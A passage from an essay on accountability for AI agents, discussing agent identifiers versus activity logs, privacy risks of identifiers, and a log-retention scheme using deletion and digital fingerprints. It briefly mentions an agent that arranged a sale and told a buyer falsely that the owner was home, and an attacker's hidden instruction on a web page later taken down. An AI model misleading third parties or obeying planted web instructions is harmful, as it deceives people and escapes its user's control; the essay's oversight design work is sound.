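A log is little use to a stranger who doesn't know whose agent contacted them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares activity logs with agent identifiers, which show other people that they are dealing with an AI agent and may include details about it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session, partly so that people know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

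Identifiers and logs serve different purposes. With an identifier, the buyer outside Matt Robb's house could have known that Meta's agent had arranged the sale, and might have had a way to report it. He still could not have found out why the agent told him that Robb was there. A log could have shown Robb and Meta the reason, but only after the buyer's wasted journey.

Both raise privacy problems. If an agent shows every shop the same identifier, the shops can combine their records and follow the user from one to another. Showing each shop a different identifier would prevent this, but the agent's provider would still need to trace each one after a complaint. The provider would then hold the complete list of identifiers, which police or a hacker might want.

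An agent's log is even more sensitive than a medical device's. Ross Compton's pacing device held his heart rhythms, but a personal agent's log could hold his emails, purchases and medical appointments. The approach suggested for brain stimulators would help here too. The gateway could keep commands, approvals and confirmations for a year but delete the text of emails and web pages after 60 days, long enough for a fraudulent purchase to appear on a monthly card statement. The user could hold the only key to that text. After deleting a page's text, the gateway could keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that reveals almost nothing about it. An investigator could then check whether a copy of the page produced later matched the original. But an attacker would probably have taken the page down by then, and nobody could recover the hidden instruction from the fingerprint.
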